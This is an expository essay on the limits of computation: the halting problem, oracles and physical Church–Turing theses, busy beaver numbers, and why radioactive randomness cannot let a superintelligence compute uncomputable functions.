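# Turing-machine limits, physical randomness and superintelligence

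## What a Turing machine cannot do

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a mechanical, step-by-step method can solve. Its central discovery, made in the 1930s, is that no such method can solve some precisely stated problems. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any computer program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing's idealised computer, the Turing machine, cannot solve it. Neither can an ordinary digital computer, because a Turing machine with enough time and tape can do anything a digital computer can. Since AI systems run on digital computers, the result raises the question of whether a superintelligence could decide if any given program stops.

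*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines a superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, it describes tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them in a tenth of the time or less. Because this definition compares the system with people, a system could meet it by a wide margin and still fail completely at some tasks. The report lists the halting problem among the limits that would bind a superintelligence, which is correct if the system is equivalent to a Turing machine. Whether every possible machine is equivalent to one depends on physics.

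### The machine and its table

In 1936 "computer" was a job title, and Turing wanted to model what a human clerk does when calculating by rote. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes a machine with a tape of squares, as long as the calculation requires, and a scanner that reads one square at a time. The scanner is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a finite table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next.

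A Turing machine needs only one state and a two-line table to add one to a number written as a row of 1s. When it reads a 1, it moves right and stays in the same state. When it reads a blank, it writes a 1 and stops. If the scanner starts at the left end of three 1s, it moves right three times, writes a fourth 1 and stops. If the second line instead has the machine write a 1, move right and stay in the same state, it will print 1s forever.

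A table is a finite string of symbols, so a tape can hold it. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which reads any other machine's table and input and reproduces that machine's behaviour step by step. Modern computers are universal machines except that their memory is finite, and their programs correspond to the tables on the tape. A program can therefore take another program, or its own text, as input.

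It also follows that one can number all the programs: first, second, third and so on. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are vastly more real numbers than whole numbers. There are therefore vastly more real numbers than programs, and most real numbers have decimal expansions that no program can print. This counting argument proves that uncomputable things exist, but it does not identify any that people would care about, such as the halting problem.

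### Why no program decides halting

Turing was working on the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or "decision problem", which David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had called the main problem of mathematical logic in 1928. They wanted a mechanical method for deciding whether any given formula of basic predicate logic is provable. Turing proved that no Turing machine can do this. Alonzo Church had reached the same negative conclusion a few months earlier by a different method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the halting problem in its familiar form comes from Martin Davis in the early 1950s. Turing worked with the closely related question of whether a machine goes on printing digits forever.

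The modern proof is short.

1. Suppose that someone has written a program H that decides halting. H takes the text of a program p and a data string x. It always finishes, and it prints "stops" if p would stop on x and "runs forever" if p would not.
2. Use H to write a second program, D. Given the text of a program p, D runs H on the pair (p, p), which amounts to checking what p would do with its own text as input. If H prints "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.
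3. D is an ordinary program, so it has a text. Call that text d, and run D on d.
4. Suppose D stops on d. Then H, being correct, printed "stops" for the pair (d, d). But that output sends D into its endless loop, so D does not stop.
5. Suppose instead that D runs forever on d. Then H printed "runs forever", and that output makes D stop.
6. Either way there is a contradiction. The step from H to D was routine programming, so the fault lies in the assumption that H exists.

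Logicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a grid with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, where each cell records whether that program stops on that text. D does the opposite of what each diagonal cell records, so it differs from every row in at least one cell. But D is itself a program, so it would also have to match one of the rows.

The proof assumes only that H is a program that always gives the right answer. It doesn't depend on how clever H is, how long it takes or how it came to exist. Even an enormous neural network that has learned all of mathematics is a program once its weights and software are fixed, so the six steps apply to it. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

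Half of the problem is easy, though. To confirm that a program stops, run it and wait. The trouble is with programs that are still running, because there is no general rule for when to give up. (A program that prints "runs forever" at the outset and corrects itself if the run ends will always settle on the right answer, but nobody watching can tell when it has settled.)

The theorem rules out a single method that decides for every program whether it stops, but it does not rule out deciding any particular program. For any one program and input, one of two trivial deciders is correct: the program that prints "stops" or the program that prints "runs forever". The difficulty is finding out which. Consider a program that works through all positive whole numbers x, y and z and all exponents n above 2, and stops if it ever finds that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. For about three and a half centuries, nobody knew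 whether it would stop. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995, showed that it runs forever. A superintelligence might settle the question for many programs that mathematicians cannot yet decide.

It could not settle every case. Suppose a cautious system C never gives a wrong verdict but may stay silent on hard cases, and build D from C in the same way as before. When D runs on its own text, either verdict from C would be wrong, so C prints nothing, and D runs forever waiting for a verdict. Anyone who knows that C is reliable can work this out and write an improved system with the missing case built in. But the same method finds a gap in the improved system, and in every later improvement. So the answer to the opening question is no for a superintelligence that is a program, even though it might do far better than any human.

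### Machines with an oracle

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing added an "oracle" to the ordinary Turing machine. An oracle is an imagined device that correctly answers any question of one fixed kind in a single step. He did not explain how it might work, except to say that it could not be a machine.

If the oracle answers halting questions, an ordinary machine connected to it can decide whether any ordinary program halts by passing the question on. The machine could have settled Fermat's Last Theorem in one step, without a proof, by submitting the search program described above and reading off the answer.

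But a machine with an oracle can also run programs that call the oracle, and the oracle decides halting only for programs without such calls. Suppose that some program with oracle calls decides halting for all programs with oracle calls. The six steps apply to it just as they did to H, because they did not depend on how H worked. Deciding halting for these machines therefore takes a stronger oracle, machines with that oracle have their own halting problem, and so on without end. Even a hypercomputer, a hypothetical machine that computes something no Turing machine can, would thus be unable to answer some questions about machines like itself.

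Nobody has built an oracle, but the idea is useful for measuring exactly what an exotic machine would gain. Anyone who claims that a physical process takes a computer beyond Turing's limit is claiming that the process acts as an oracle for a question no program can answer.

### From clerks to physics

The halting theorem is about Turing machines. Concluding that no machine of any kind can solve the halting problem requires a further premise, and people use the name "Church–Turing thesis" for several premises of very different strength.

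The original thesis is about what a person can calculate. It says that a Turing machine can calculate whatever an effective method can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an effective method as a finite list of exact instructions that, if carried out without error, gives the result in a finite number of steps, and that a person could follow with paper and pencil and without insight or ingenuity. Logicians have good reasons to accept the thesis. Church, Turing and others defined calculability in very different ways, and all the definitions turned out to pick out the same functions. Turing also argued that a clerk can tell apart only finitely many symbols, take in only so many squares of paper at a glance, and pass through only finitely many relevant states of mind, so a machine with a finite table of instructions can reproduce every step. He did not regard this as a mathematical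 proof, and wrote that all such arguments are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition".

These reasons are persuasive, but they apply only to machines that work like clerks. The encyclopedia gives the example of an accelerating Turing machine, which takes one minute over its first step, half a minute over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. To decide whether a program halts, the machine writes "runs forever" on a chosen square, simulates the program, and changes the answer if the simulation stops. After two minutes it has completed infinitely many steps and the square holds the correct answer. This does not contradict the halting theorem, which is about ordinary Turing machines, because they cannot complete infinitely many steps. The objections to the accelerating machine all come from physics.

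In *Physical Computability Theses*, Copeland and Shagrir (2020) distinguish and name three claims about what physics permits. The modest thesis is that no physical computing system computes a function that Turing machines cannot. The bold thesis is that a universal Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system, whether or not it is a computer, to any desired accuracy. The super-bold thesis is that every physical aspect of the behaviour of any physical system is computable. The super-bold thesis implies the bold thesis, which implies the modest one.

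The solar system shows what the super-bold thesis adds to the bold one. The bold thesis requires only that a Turing machine can work out where every planet will be on any given date, as closely as one likes, and this may well be possible. Whether the planets will stay within some fixed distance of one another for all time could still be undecidable, because no single date settles it. Similarly, each step of a universal Turing machine is easy to calculate, but whether the machine will ever stop is in general undecidable. The super-bold thesis could therefore be false without helping anyone to compute anything, since there might be facts about matter that no program can predict and no device can exploit.

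Copeland and Shagrir regard all three theses as open empirical hypotheses. In an earlier article, *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?* (2019), they wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that the strongest thesis is false in the actual universe, but that it would be premature to call it true. Genewein and colleagues lean further towards acceptance, describing the assumption that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process with finite resources as a widely accepted conjecture, though they note that the physicist Roger Penrose disputes it.

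The modest thesis has the firmest support, thanks to Turing's student Robin Gandy. In 1980 he set out four axioms for machines that work in discrete, deterministic steps. Among other things, the axioms set a lower limit on the size of a machine's parts and an upper limit on the speed of its signals. Gandy proved that a Turing machine can calculate anything these machines can, even if they change any number of their parts at once. The proof covers only machines that satisfy the axioms. Gandy excluded analogue devices, which work with continuous quantities, and most proposed hypercomputers also fall outside the axioms.

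The modest thesis is the most relevant one to the prospects of a superintelligence. In *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, Piccinini (2011) added the condition that a physical process counts as a relevant computation only if a finite observer could use it to obtain the desired values. He argued that the proposed counterexamples were still far from refuting the thesis by that standard.

It is hard to say what a physical system computes without first fixing the code that turns its physical states into symbols. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) shows that the same natural system can often be read as carrying out infinitely many different computations, depending on the code. With a manufactured computer, the engineer fixes the code beforehand. If the code could be chosen afterwards, a person who somehow already knew which programs stop could pick one under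 which a dripping tap spells out the list, but the information would come entirely from that person.

### Finite memory and the cost of waiting

Unlike Turing machines, real computers have finite memory, so whether their programs halt is decidable in principle.

Running a computer with one kilobyte of memory for 2⁸¹⁹² steps is enough to determine whether it will ever stop, provided that the kilobyte includes everything that affects its next step and the computer receives no outside input. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, so the machine has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. Each state determines the next, so if any state repeats, the machine will go through the same cycle forever. If it has not stopped after 2⁸¹⁹² steps, it must have repeated a state, because it has gone through more states than there are different ones, and it will therefore run forever. The check needs only a counter, which takes up about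 another kilobyte.

The method is correct but impractical. The number 2⁸¹⁹² has 2,467 digits. A computer that took 10¹⁸ steps a second would need more than 10²⁴⁴⁰ years to finish, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Many programs can be settled much sooner, because they fall into a short loop or because someone finds a proof, but these shortcuts work only for particular programs. The method also requires the machine to be closed. If a keyboard, a network connection or a source of random events is attached, the present state no longer determines the next, so a repeated state doesn't prove that the program will run forever.

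The kilobyte machine illustrates the difference between computability, which concerns whether a method exists at all, and complexity, which concerns how much time and memory the method takes. Much of complexity theory is about two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NP. P contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP contains the problems for which every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a Turing machine can check within the same kind of time limit.

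Satisfiability is the textbook example of a problem in NP. The problem is to decide whether a logical formula with many true-or-false variables can be made true by some setting of those variables. Checking one proposed setting is quick. But 300 variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe, and nobody knows a method whose running time avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The number of settings is still finite, so a machine could in principle try them all. Every problem in NP is decidable for this reason, and a proof that P equals NP would not make the halting problem decidable.

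Peter Shor's algorithm for quantum computers finds the prime factors of a large number much faster than the best known method for ordinary computers. An ordinary computer can still find the same factors if it runs for long enough.

Limits on how efficiently problems can be solved are also less secure than the halting theorem, which is proved for all Turing machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the claim that P differs from NP as a standard but unproved assumption. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis among the recent output of AI systems. This stronger conjecture holds that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. A correct refutation would mean that some hard problems can be solved faster than most theorists expect, though it would not show that P equals NP. Genewein and colleagues also point out that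 approximate methods often do well in practice on problems that are very hard in the worst case, so the worst case is not always the one that matters.

Anyone who proposes a machine that would outdo Turing's therefore has three questions to answer:

- Is it possible in principle? Mathematics settles this, and while it excludes a program that decides halting, it does not exclude an accelerating machine.
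- Does physics allow it? The modest thesis is a bet that it does not, and the bet could lose.
- Is it affordable? Time, memory and energy are all finite, and a single kilobyte is enough to turn a decidable problem into one that nobody will ever solve by waiting.

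## The busy beaver problem and how soon undecidability is felt

The halting theorem leaves open how complicated a program must be before nobody can tell whether it stops. If only huge and contrived programs caused trouble, the theorem would matter little in practice. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó devised a game that gives a way to measure this. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states, using only the symbols 0 and 1, can take before stopping when it starts on a tape full of 0s.

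S(n) is a definite whole number for every n, because there are only finitely many n-state machines. But no program can calculate it for every n. If one could, we could decide whether any n-state machine stops by calculating S(n) and running the machine for that many steps. If it was still running after that, it would never stop. The method would also cover programs with an input, since extra states can first write the input on the tape. It would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Any overestimate of S(n) would also work as the time limit, so no computable formula stays above S(n) for every n.

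None of this prevents anyone from finding S(n) for a particular n, and for small n people have done so.

### A two-state machine by hand

The following machine has states A and B and starts in A.

- In state A, if it reads 0, it writes 1, moves right and enters B. If it reads 1, it leaves the 1, moves left and enters B.
- In state B, if it reads 0, it writes 1, moves left and enters A. If it reads 1, it has no rule to follow, so it stops.

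By the usual convention, the failed attempt to find a rule counts as the last step. Only four squares of the tape matter.

| Step | State | Symbol read | Action | The four squares afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | write 1, move right | 0 0 1 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | write 1, move left | 0 0 1 1 |
| 3 | A | 1 | keep 1, move left | 0 0 1 1 |
| 4 | B | 0 | write 1, move left | 0 1 1 1 |
| 5 | A | 0 | write 1, move right | 1 1 1 1 |
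| 6 | B | 1 | stop | 1 1 1 1 |

No two-state machine that stops takes more than six steps, so S(2) = 6. There are 6,561 two-state tables, but most duplicate others or differ only in rules that the machine never reaches. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, reduced them to 61 machines, of which 19 stop and 42 run forever. A two-state machine that takes a seventh step will never stop.

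The next values are S(3) = 21 and S(4) = 107. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless", but Allen Brady published a proof of its value in 1983. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the record.

### The five-state proof

In 2022 Tristan Stérin set up the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online project to prove that. Hundreds of people joined. Most contributors had no academic post, and some never gave their names. In the spring of 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof that S(5) = 47,176,870. The proof is written for Coq (now called Rocq), a program that checks every step of a formal argument.

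There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state tables. To avoid running them all, the proof starts from an empty table and adds a rule only when a machine reaches a step that has none. The proof then creates one new machine for each useful way to fill the gap. This leaves 181,385,789 machines, and the proof establishes whether each one stops. Blanchard and colleagues give the following approximate breakdown.

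| Method | Machines decided |
|---|---|
| Short simulation and a search for repeating behaviour | 175,373,810 |
| Closed sets of configurations | 6,011,759 |
| Simulation for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Reduction to a machine already decided | 24 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

A configuration is a complete snapshot of the machine: its state, its position and the contents of its tape. To prove that a machine never stops, it is enough to find a set of configurations that includes the starting one, excludes any in which the machine stops, and contains the result of every step taken from within it. For a machine that moves right forever and prints 1s, the set could be every tape that holds a row of 1s with the scanner on the blank square just after it. Each step adds a 1 to the row, so the result is still in the set.

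Every general method failed on thirteen machines. Maja Kądziołka and Jason Yuen supplied individual proofs for twelve of them. One of the thirteen, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The formal proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long. A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only a 121-line file containing the definitions and the theorem statement.

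### Six states and Antihydra

With one more state, the numbers become too large to write out. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page that members of the Challenge maintain, the record holder is a machine that mxdys found in June 2025. It gives a lower bound for S(6) of 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. If X is a tower of eight 10s and Y is a tower of X 10s, the machine runs for more steps than a tower of Y 10s before it stops. The proof relies on rules that summarise enormous numbers of steps at once, rather than on running the machine.

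A person watching this machine could not in practice distinguish it from one that runs forever. Other six-state machines are hard for a different reason. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* describes one that the Challenge's contributors singled out in June 2024. Its behaviour reduces to simple arithmetic, starting with the number 8 and a counter at 0. Each step adds 2 to the counter if the number is even or subtracts 1 if it is odd, then adds to the number half of itself, rounded down. The machine stops if the counter ever reaches −1.

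The number takes the values 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and 135, and after these eight rounds the counter is at 10. Antihydra therefore stops only if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Contributors have followed it for 2³⁸ (about 275 billion) rounds, by which time the counter had passed 2³⁷.

It almost certainly never stops. Suppose odd and even numbers turned up like heads and tails, and let r be the chance that the counter ever falls one below its current value. Half the time it falls at once. Otherwise it rises by 2 and must then fall by 3, so r = ½ + ½r³, which gives r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. For the counter to fall from above 2³⁷ to −1, this would have to happen more than 2³⁷ times in succession, and the probability of that has more than 28 billion zeros after the decimal point.

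But each number determines the next, and nobody has proved that the numbers will keep behaving like coin tosses. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a bad probabilistic model can predict with certainty that a machine will stop even when a proof shows that it won't. They expect a proof for Antihydra to be very hard because the question resembles the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to settle for decades. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1.

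Nobody can establish S(6) without settling whether Antihydra halts, because if it does, it might run longer than the current record. On 30 October 2026, mxdys's list of undecided six-state machines still had 608 entries, counting equivalent machines once. Echoing Brady, Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

### Where set theory gives out

A clever idea may be all it takes to settle whether Antihydra halts. For some larger machines, mathematicians have proved that the standard axioms of mathematics are not enough to settle the question.

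Larger machines can encode famous problems. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and a machine with 25 states can test the even numbers one by one and stop if it finds an exception. Another machine can test the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory, or ZF, from which almost all of modern mathematics can be derived. It works through every possible proof from these axioms and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1, so it runs forever if and only if ZF is free of contradiction.

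Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that ZF, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that this machine runs forever. Suppose the machine has n states and ZF could prove that S(n) = v for some number v. ZF can also prove what happens in any finite run, including that the machine is still running after v steps. Together these would prove that the machine never stops, which Gödel's theorem rules out. ZF therefore cannot prove the value of S(n).

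*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit bound, 7,910 states, though its construction relies on a result with no published proof. Others soon made the machine much smaller. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists a record of 432 states in August 2025, followed by four new records between 11 and 21 October 2026, at 335, 254, 230 and 215 states. The discoverers of the 254- and 230-state machines used ChatGPT, and Vladimir Reshetnikov formalised the 215-state result with Claude. The wiki links to a Rocq file for the 215-state result, so others can check the proof by machine, although the result is very recent.

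Standard set theory therefore cannot determine S(n) for 215 or more states, assuming that it is consistent and proves no falsehoods about such machines. It is known to determine S(n) only up to five states, so the threshold at which it first fails could be anywhere from 6 to 215. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once guessed that the threshold was no higher than 20. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, written after the new six-state records, he considered lowering his guess to 7, 8 or 9.

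If mathematicians add an axiom saying that certain extremely large infinite sets, called subtle cardinals, exist, they can prove that ZF is consistent and hence that the 215-state machine never stops. But this stronger theory cannot prove its own consistency either. The wiki lists a 493-state machine for which a theory of this kind cannot settle whether the machine stops.

### Typical programs

Most programs are not like this. In the five-state proof, simulation and a search for repetition settled about 97% of the machines. Of the 133 million that run forever, only 77, or about one in 1.7 million, needed anything beyond the three most widely applicable methods.

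In 2006 Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved that, for one standard kind of Turing machine, there is a method that decides halting for a share of all n-state machines that approaches 100% as n grows. These machines have a tape with a left end, and they stop if they run off it. A randomly chosen machine with many states usually enters a new state at each of its early steps, so its scanner moves left and right at random. With a probability that approaches 1, it falls off the end before it has entered any state twice, so the method only has to run the machine until it falls off. The proof depends on the edge of the tape, so it does not carry over to machines whose tape is endless in both directions, as used in the busy beaver game. Even where the theorem applies, the typical machine falls off the tape before it has done anything of interest.

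Programs that people write are better evidence. Engineers use automatic termination provers to look for infinite loops in software, and these tools return "unknown" when they fail. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, tested language models on the 2,328 C programs from the termination category of a 2025 verification contest. About a third of the programs can run forever on some input. The task was to predict whether each program stops on every input and, if the answer was no, to describe an infinite run in a form that a separate tool could check.

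The contest deducts more points for wrong answers than it awards for correct ones. A correct "stops" earns 2 points, and a correct "runs forever" earns 1 point if the description passes the check. A wrong "runs forever" loses 16 points and a wrong "stops" loses 32. Sultan and colleagues took ten answers for each program and counted the result as "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed. On this basis GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third in the contest, behind a specialised prover called PROTON. GPT-4o, an older model without a reasoning mode, scored 546 with ten answers per program and −5,145 with one.

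The models were much worse at proof. Of the non-terminating programs that GPT-5 identified correctly, it gave a valid description of an infinite run for only 41%. A "stops" verdict required no proof. Performance also fell as the programs became longer. These were 2025 models, and current ones may well do better. But a model could score highly on contest programs and still fail completely on a machine like Antihydra, because software usually stops for a reason its author had in mind, and nobody designed Antihydra.

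### What a superintelligence could add

AI systems already contribute to busy beaver research beyond the October records. According to BusyBeaverWiki, they have helped with many of the last thousand or so undecided six-state machines. In March 2026, according to the wiki's *TMBR* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 helped contributors reach a tentative proof of a new value in a version of the game for Fractran, a programming language made of fractions. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), described a Gemini-based system built by researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge. The system found and formally proved rules that describe the behaviour of 11 six-state machines with no previously documented analysis. Whether those machines stop is still unknown, but the rules allow the question to be stated clearly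 for each one. It may be very hard to answer, because the rules resemble those of Antihydra.

A superintelligence could plausibly go much further. It might decide most of the remaining six-state machines, prove whether Antihydra halts, or show that ZF cannot determine S(6). If it did establish S(6), the number would be too large to use as a time limit, so the useful results would be the proofs about individual machines.

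A superintelligence could not, however, find S(n) for every n. If it is a program that receives nothing from outside and never outputs a false busy beaver number, we can write it as a Turing machine and add states that wait for it to output S(k), then run for one step more than that number and stop. If the combined machine had k states or fewer, it would stop after more than S(k) steps, which contradicts the definition of S(k), so the superintelligence never outputs S(k). Recording k takes far fewer than k states, so the argument applies to every k beyond a point not much larger than the program's number of states. However long the superintelligence runs, it will output only finitely many values.

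The size of a system with billions of weights would become an obstacle only far beyond 215 states, so its axioms would limit it first. A superintelligence that accepted only what follows from ZF could not establish the value of S(215), however intelligent it was. To do so, it would have to adopt new axioms, and it could not prove from ZF that they are consistent.

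## A computer connected to a radioactive source

The argument that a superintelligence can output only finitely many busy beaver numbers assumed that it receives no outside input. Real computers do receive input, and random physical events are among the simplest kinds to add. Radioactive decay is the usual example because, according to standard quantum mechanics, nothing determines in advance when a particular nucleus will decay. A computer connected to a radioactive source can almost certainly produce output that no Turing machine could, but it still cannot solve the halting problem or compute any other function that a Turing machine cannot.

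### From decays to bits

A Geiger counter next to a weak radioactive source clicks at irregular moments. To get a random bit, a computer times two successive intervals between clicks. It writes 0 if the first is shorter and 1 if the second is shorter, and it ignores the pair if its clock measures them as equal. Then it starts again with two new intervals. The intervals are independent and follow the same distribution, so either order has probability one half, however strong the source is. John Walker's HotBits, a web service that began in 1996, produced random bits this way.

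The source weakens slowly, which makes the second interval slightly longer on average. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so at a thousand clicks a second the expected difference between successive intervals is less than one part in a trillion. Swapping the roles of 0 and 1 after every comparison stops this drift from favouring either digit in the long run.

In 1951 John von Neumann described a way to remove larger biases. The computer takes the bits in pairs, writes 0 for the pair 01 and 1 for the pair 10, and discards 00 and 11. If the device produces a 1 with probability 0.6, the pairs 01 and 10 each have a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the new bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1. The computer discards the other 52% of pairs. The method works only if the original bits are independent and their bias stays constant.

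Turing discussed computers with a random element in a 1948 report. At his request, the Ferranti Mark I, which Manchester University received in 1951, had an instruction that fetched random digits from electronic noise. In a BBC talk that year, he suggested that a machine might appear to have free will if its behaviour depended on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium.

### An apparent paradox

Suppose the bits are ideal, meaning independent, exactly fair and endless. A machine that copies them to its tape will print a non-computable sequence with probability 1. The chance of matching the first n bits of any particular sequence is 2⁻ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the chance of matching the whole sequence is zero. Each program prints at most one infinite sequence, and all programs can be put in a numbered list. The chance of matching some computable sequence is therefore at most the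 sum of a list of zeros, which is zero.

Yet in 1956 *Computability by Probabilistic Machines*, by de Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro, proved that fair random bits do not let a machine compute anything new. The two results seem to conflict. At the end of *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, a set of slides on the 1956 paper, Phillips objects that its conclusions seem to be "nonsense", because a fair coin produces a non-computable sequence with probability 1.

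Both results are correct. To compute a function, a machine has to reliably give the one right answer for each input. The copying machine prints a different sequence every time it runs, and two copies will disagree on about half their bits. Nobody could have asked a question beforehand whose answer was one of those sequences.

A probabilistic machine is a Turing machine that may also read random bits. Under the usual definition, it computes a function f if, for every input x, it outputs f(x) with probability greater than one half. An ordinary Turing machine T can then compute f as follows.

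1. T works in stages. At stage n, it simulates the first n steps of the probabilistic machine on input x, once for every possible sequence of n coin tosses.
2. When a simulated run stops with an answer after k tosses, T credits that answer with 2⁻ᵏ, which is the probability of those k tosses. It credits each such run only once.
3. As soon as one answer has a credit of more than one half, T prints it and stops.
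4. T always stops. The correct answer has a total probability above one half, and this total is a sum over runs that each use finitely many tosses. Some finite number of those runs must therefore already add up to more than one half.
5. T is never wrong. If a wrong answer had a credit above one half, its probability and that of the correct answer would add up to more than 1.

For example, suppose a machine tosses a coin and answers 7 on heads. On tails, it tosses again, answering 7 on heads and going into an endless loop on tails. After T has followed the first toss, the answer 7 has a credit of ½, which is not quite enough. After the second toss it has ¾, so T prints 7. T never has to determine that the remaining branch runs forever, so the method doesn't require a solution to the halting problem.

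The condition "more than one half" is needed because a machine can be right about any given program with probability exactly one half by ignoring the program and tossing a coin to choose between "stops" and "runs forever". Running the machine many times doesn't help, because its verdicts split about evenly.

T may have to follow 2ⁿ branches to imitate n tosses, so the proof does not settle whether random bits save time. Language models usually choose words using pseudo-random numbers, which come from a deterministic program but are hard to tell from random ones. The proof implies that replacing these numbers with bits from a radioactive source would not let a model compute any function that a Turing machine cannot.

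### Why luck does not help

Random coin tosses can't give a computer even a one-in-a-million chance of deciding halting for every program. This follows from a theorem about random oracles that Gerald Sacks proved in 1963. Suppose a computer has an infinite sequence of coin tosses as an oracle, so that a program can look up any bit. For any given non-computable set, such as the set of programs that halt, the probability that some program can use the oracle to decide what belongs to the set is zero.

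The proof again relies on a majority vote. Suppose the probability is not zero. There are only as many programs as there are whole numbers, so at least one program succeeds with some probability q greater than zero. We can cover all the coin sequences on which it succeeds with a list of finite openings, such as "starts with 0110", whose total probability is less than 2q. If the program succeeded on at most half of the sequences with each opening, its overall chance of success would be less than q, which is a contradiction. So the program succeeds more than half the time after at least one opening.

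A new program can contain that opening, try all possible continuations, and take the majority answer to each question, as T did. This program decides the set without an oracle, so the set is computable. The theorem requires only that such a program exists, and one does because the opening is a finite string, even if nobody knows which string it is.

In *Forbidden Information*, Levin credits the 1956 paper with the corresponding result for printed output. If a randomised program prints one particular infinite sequence with a probability above zero, that sequence is computable.

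### Random sequences that contain the answers

A probability of zero does not mean that no such oracle exists. Some sequences that count as perfectly random do encode the halting problem.

Little information is needed to work out which programs stop. If we have 1,000 programs, for example, we only need to know how many of them stop, because we can run them all side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest must run forever. A random guess between 0 and 1,000 has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being right, but we could not recognise a correct guess. If the guess is too high, we wait forever, and if it is too low, we stop waiting too soon and wrongly conclude that some program never stops.

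Gregory Chaitin's number Omega does the same for all programs at once. It is defined for a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another. Omega is the probability that tossing a coin for each bit produces a program that stops. Any particular program of k bits has probability 2⁻ᵏ, so Omega is the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over all the programs that stop, where k is the length of each.

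The first n binary digits of Omega are enough to decide halting for every program of up to n bits. For example, if the first three digits are 101, Omega lies between 5/8 and 6/8. A computer can run all programs side by side and add 2⁻ᵏ to a running total whenever a k-bit program halts. The total eventually reaches 5/8. Any program of three bits or fewer that is still running at that point will never halt, because halting would add at least 1/8 and bring the total to at least 6/8, which is more than Omega.

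Omega is also random in a strict sense. No program much shorter than n bits can print its first n digits, and Omega passes every statistical test that a program can carry out. If a radioactive source produced the digits of Omega by chance, nobody could tell that anything unusual had happened. But the probability of getting the first 1,000 digits right is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, and the probability of getting all of them right is zero.

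Omega is an example of a more general result, which Antonín Kučera and Péter Gács proved in the mid-1980s. For any set of whole numbers, there is a random sequence from which a program can work out the set. The proof starts with a large collection of random sequences, chosen so that a program can gradually rule out any finite block of bits that leads outside it. If the blocks are long enough, at least two always survive at each step. Someone who already knew the set could record a 0 by choosing the first surviving block in alphabetical order and a 1 by choosing the last. To read the message, a program waits until it has ruled out either every earlier block or every later one. The information about the set comes from whoever chose the blocks, and nobody chooses the bits that a radioactive source produces.

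### Conservation of information

The computer scientist Leonid Levin worked out how unlikely a lucky sequence is. He measured the information that two strings x and y have in common by

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

where K is the length of the shortest program that prints a string, or both strings in the case of K(x, y). If x and y are the same random string of 1,000 bits, each takes a program of about 1,000 bits, but a single program of about that length can print both. They share about 1,000 bits of information. If they come from separate coin tosses, they almost certainly share next to none.

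In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984), Levin proved that neither computation nor chance can be expected to increase this quantity. He compared trying to do so to torturing an uninformed witness, which "cannot give information about the crime". Processing x with a program adds at most a constant that depends on the program. Random bits can add more, but the chance of gaining n bits of information about a fixed string y is at most about 2⁻ⁿ.

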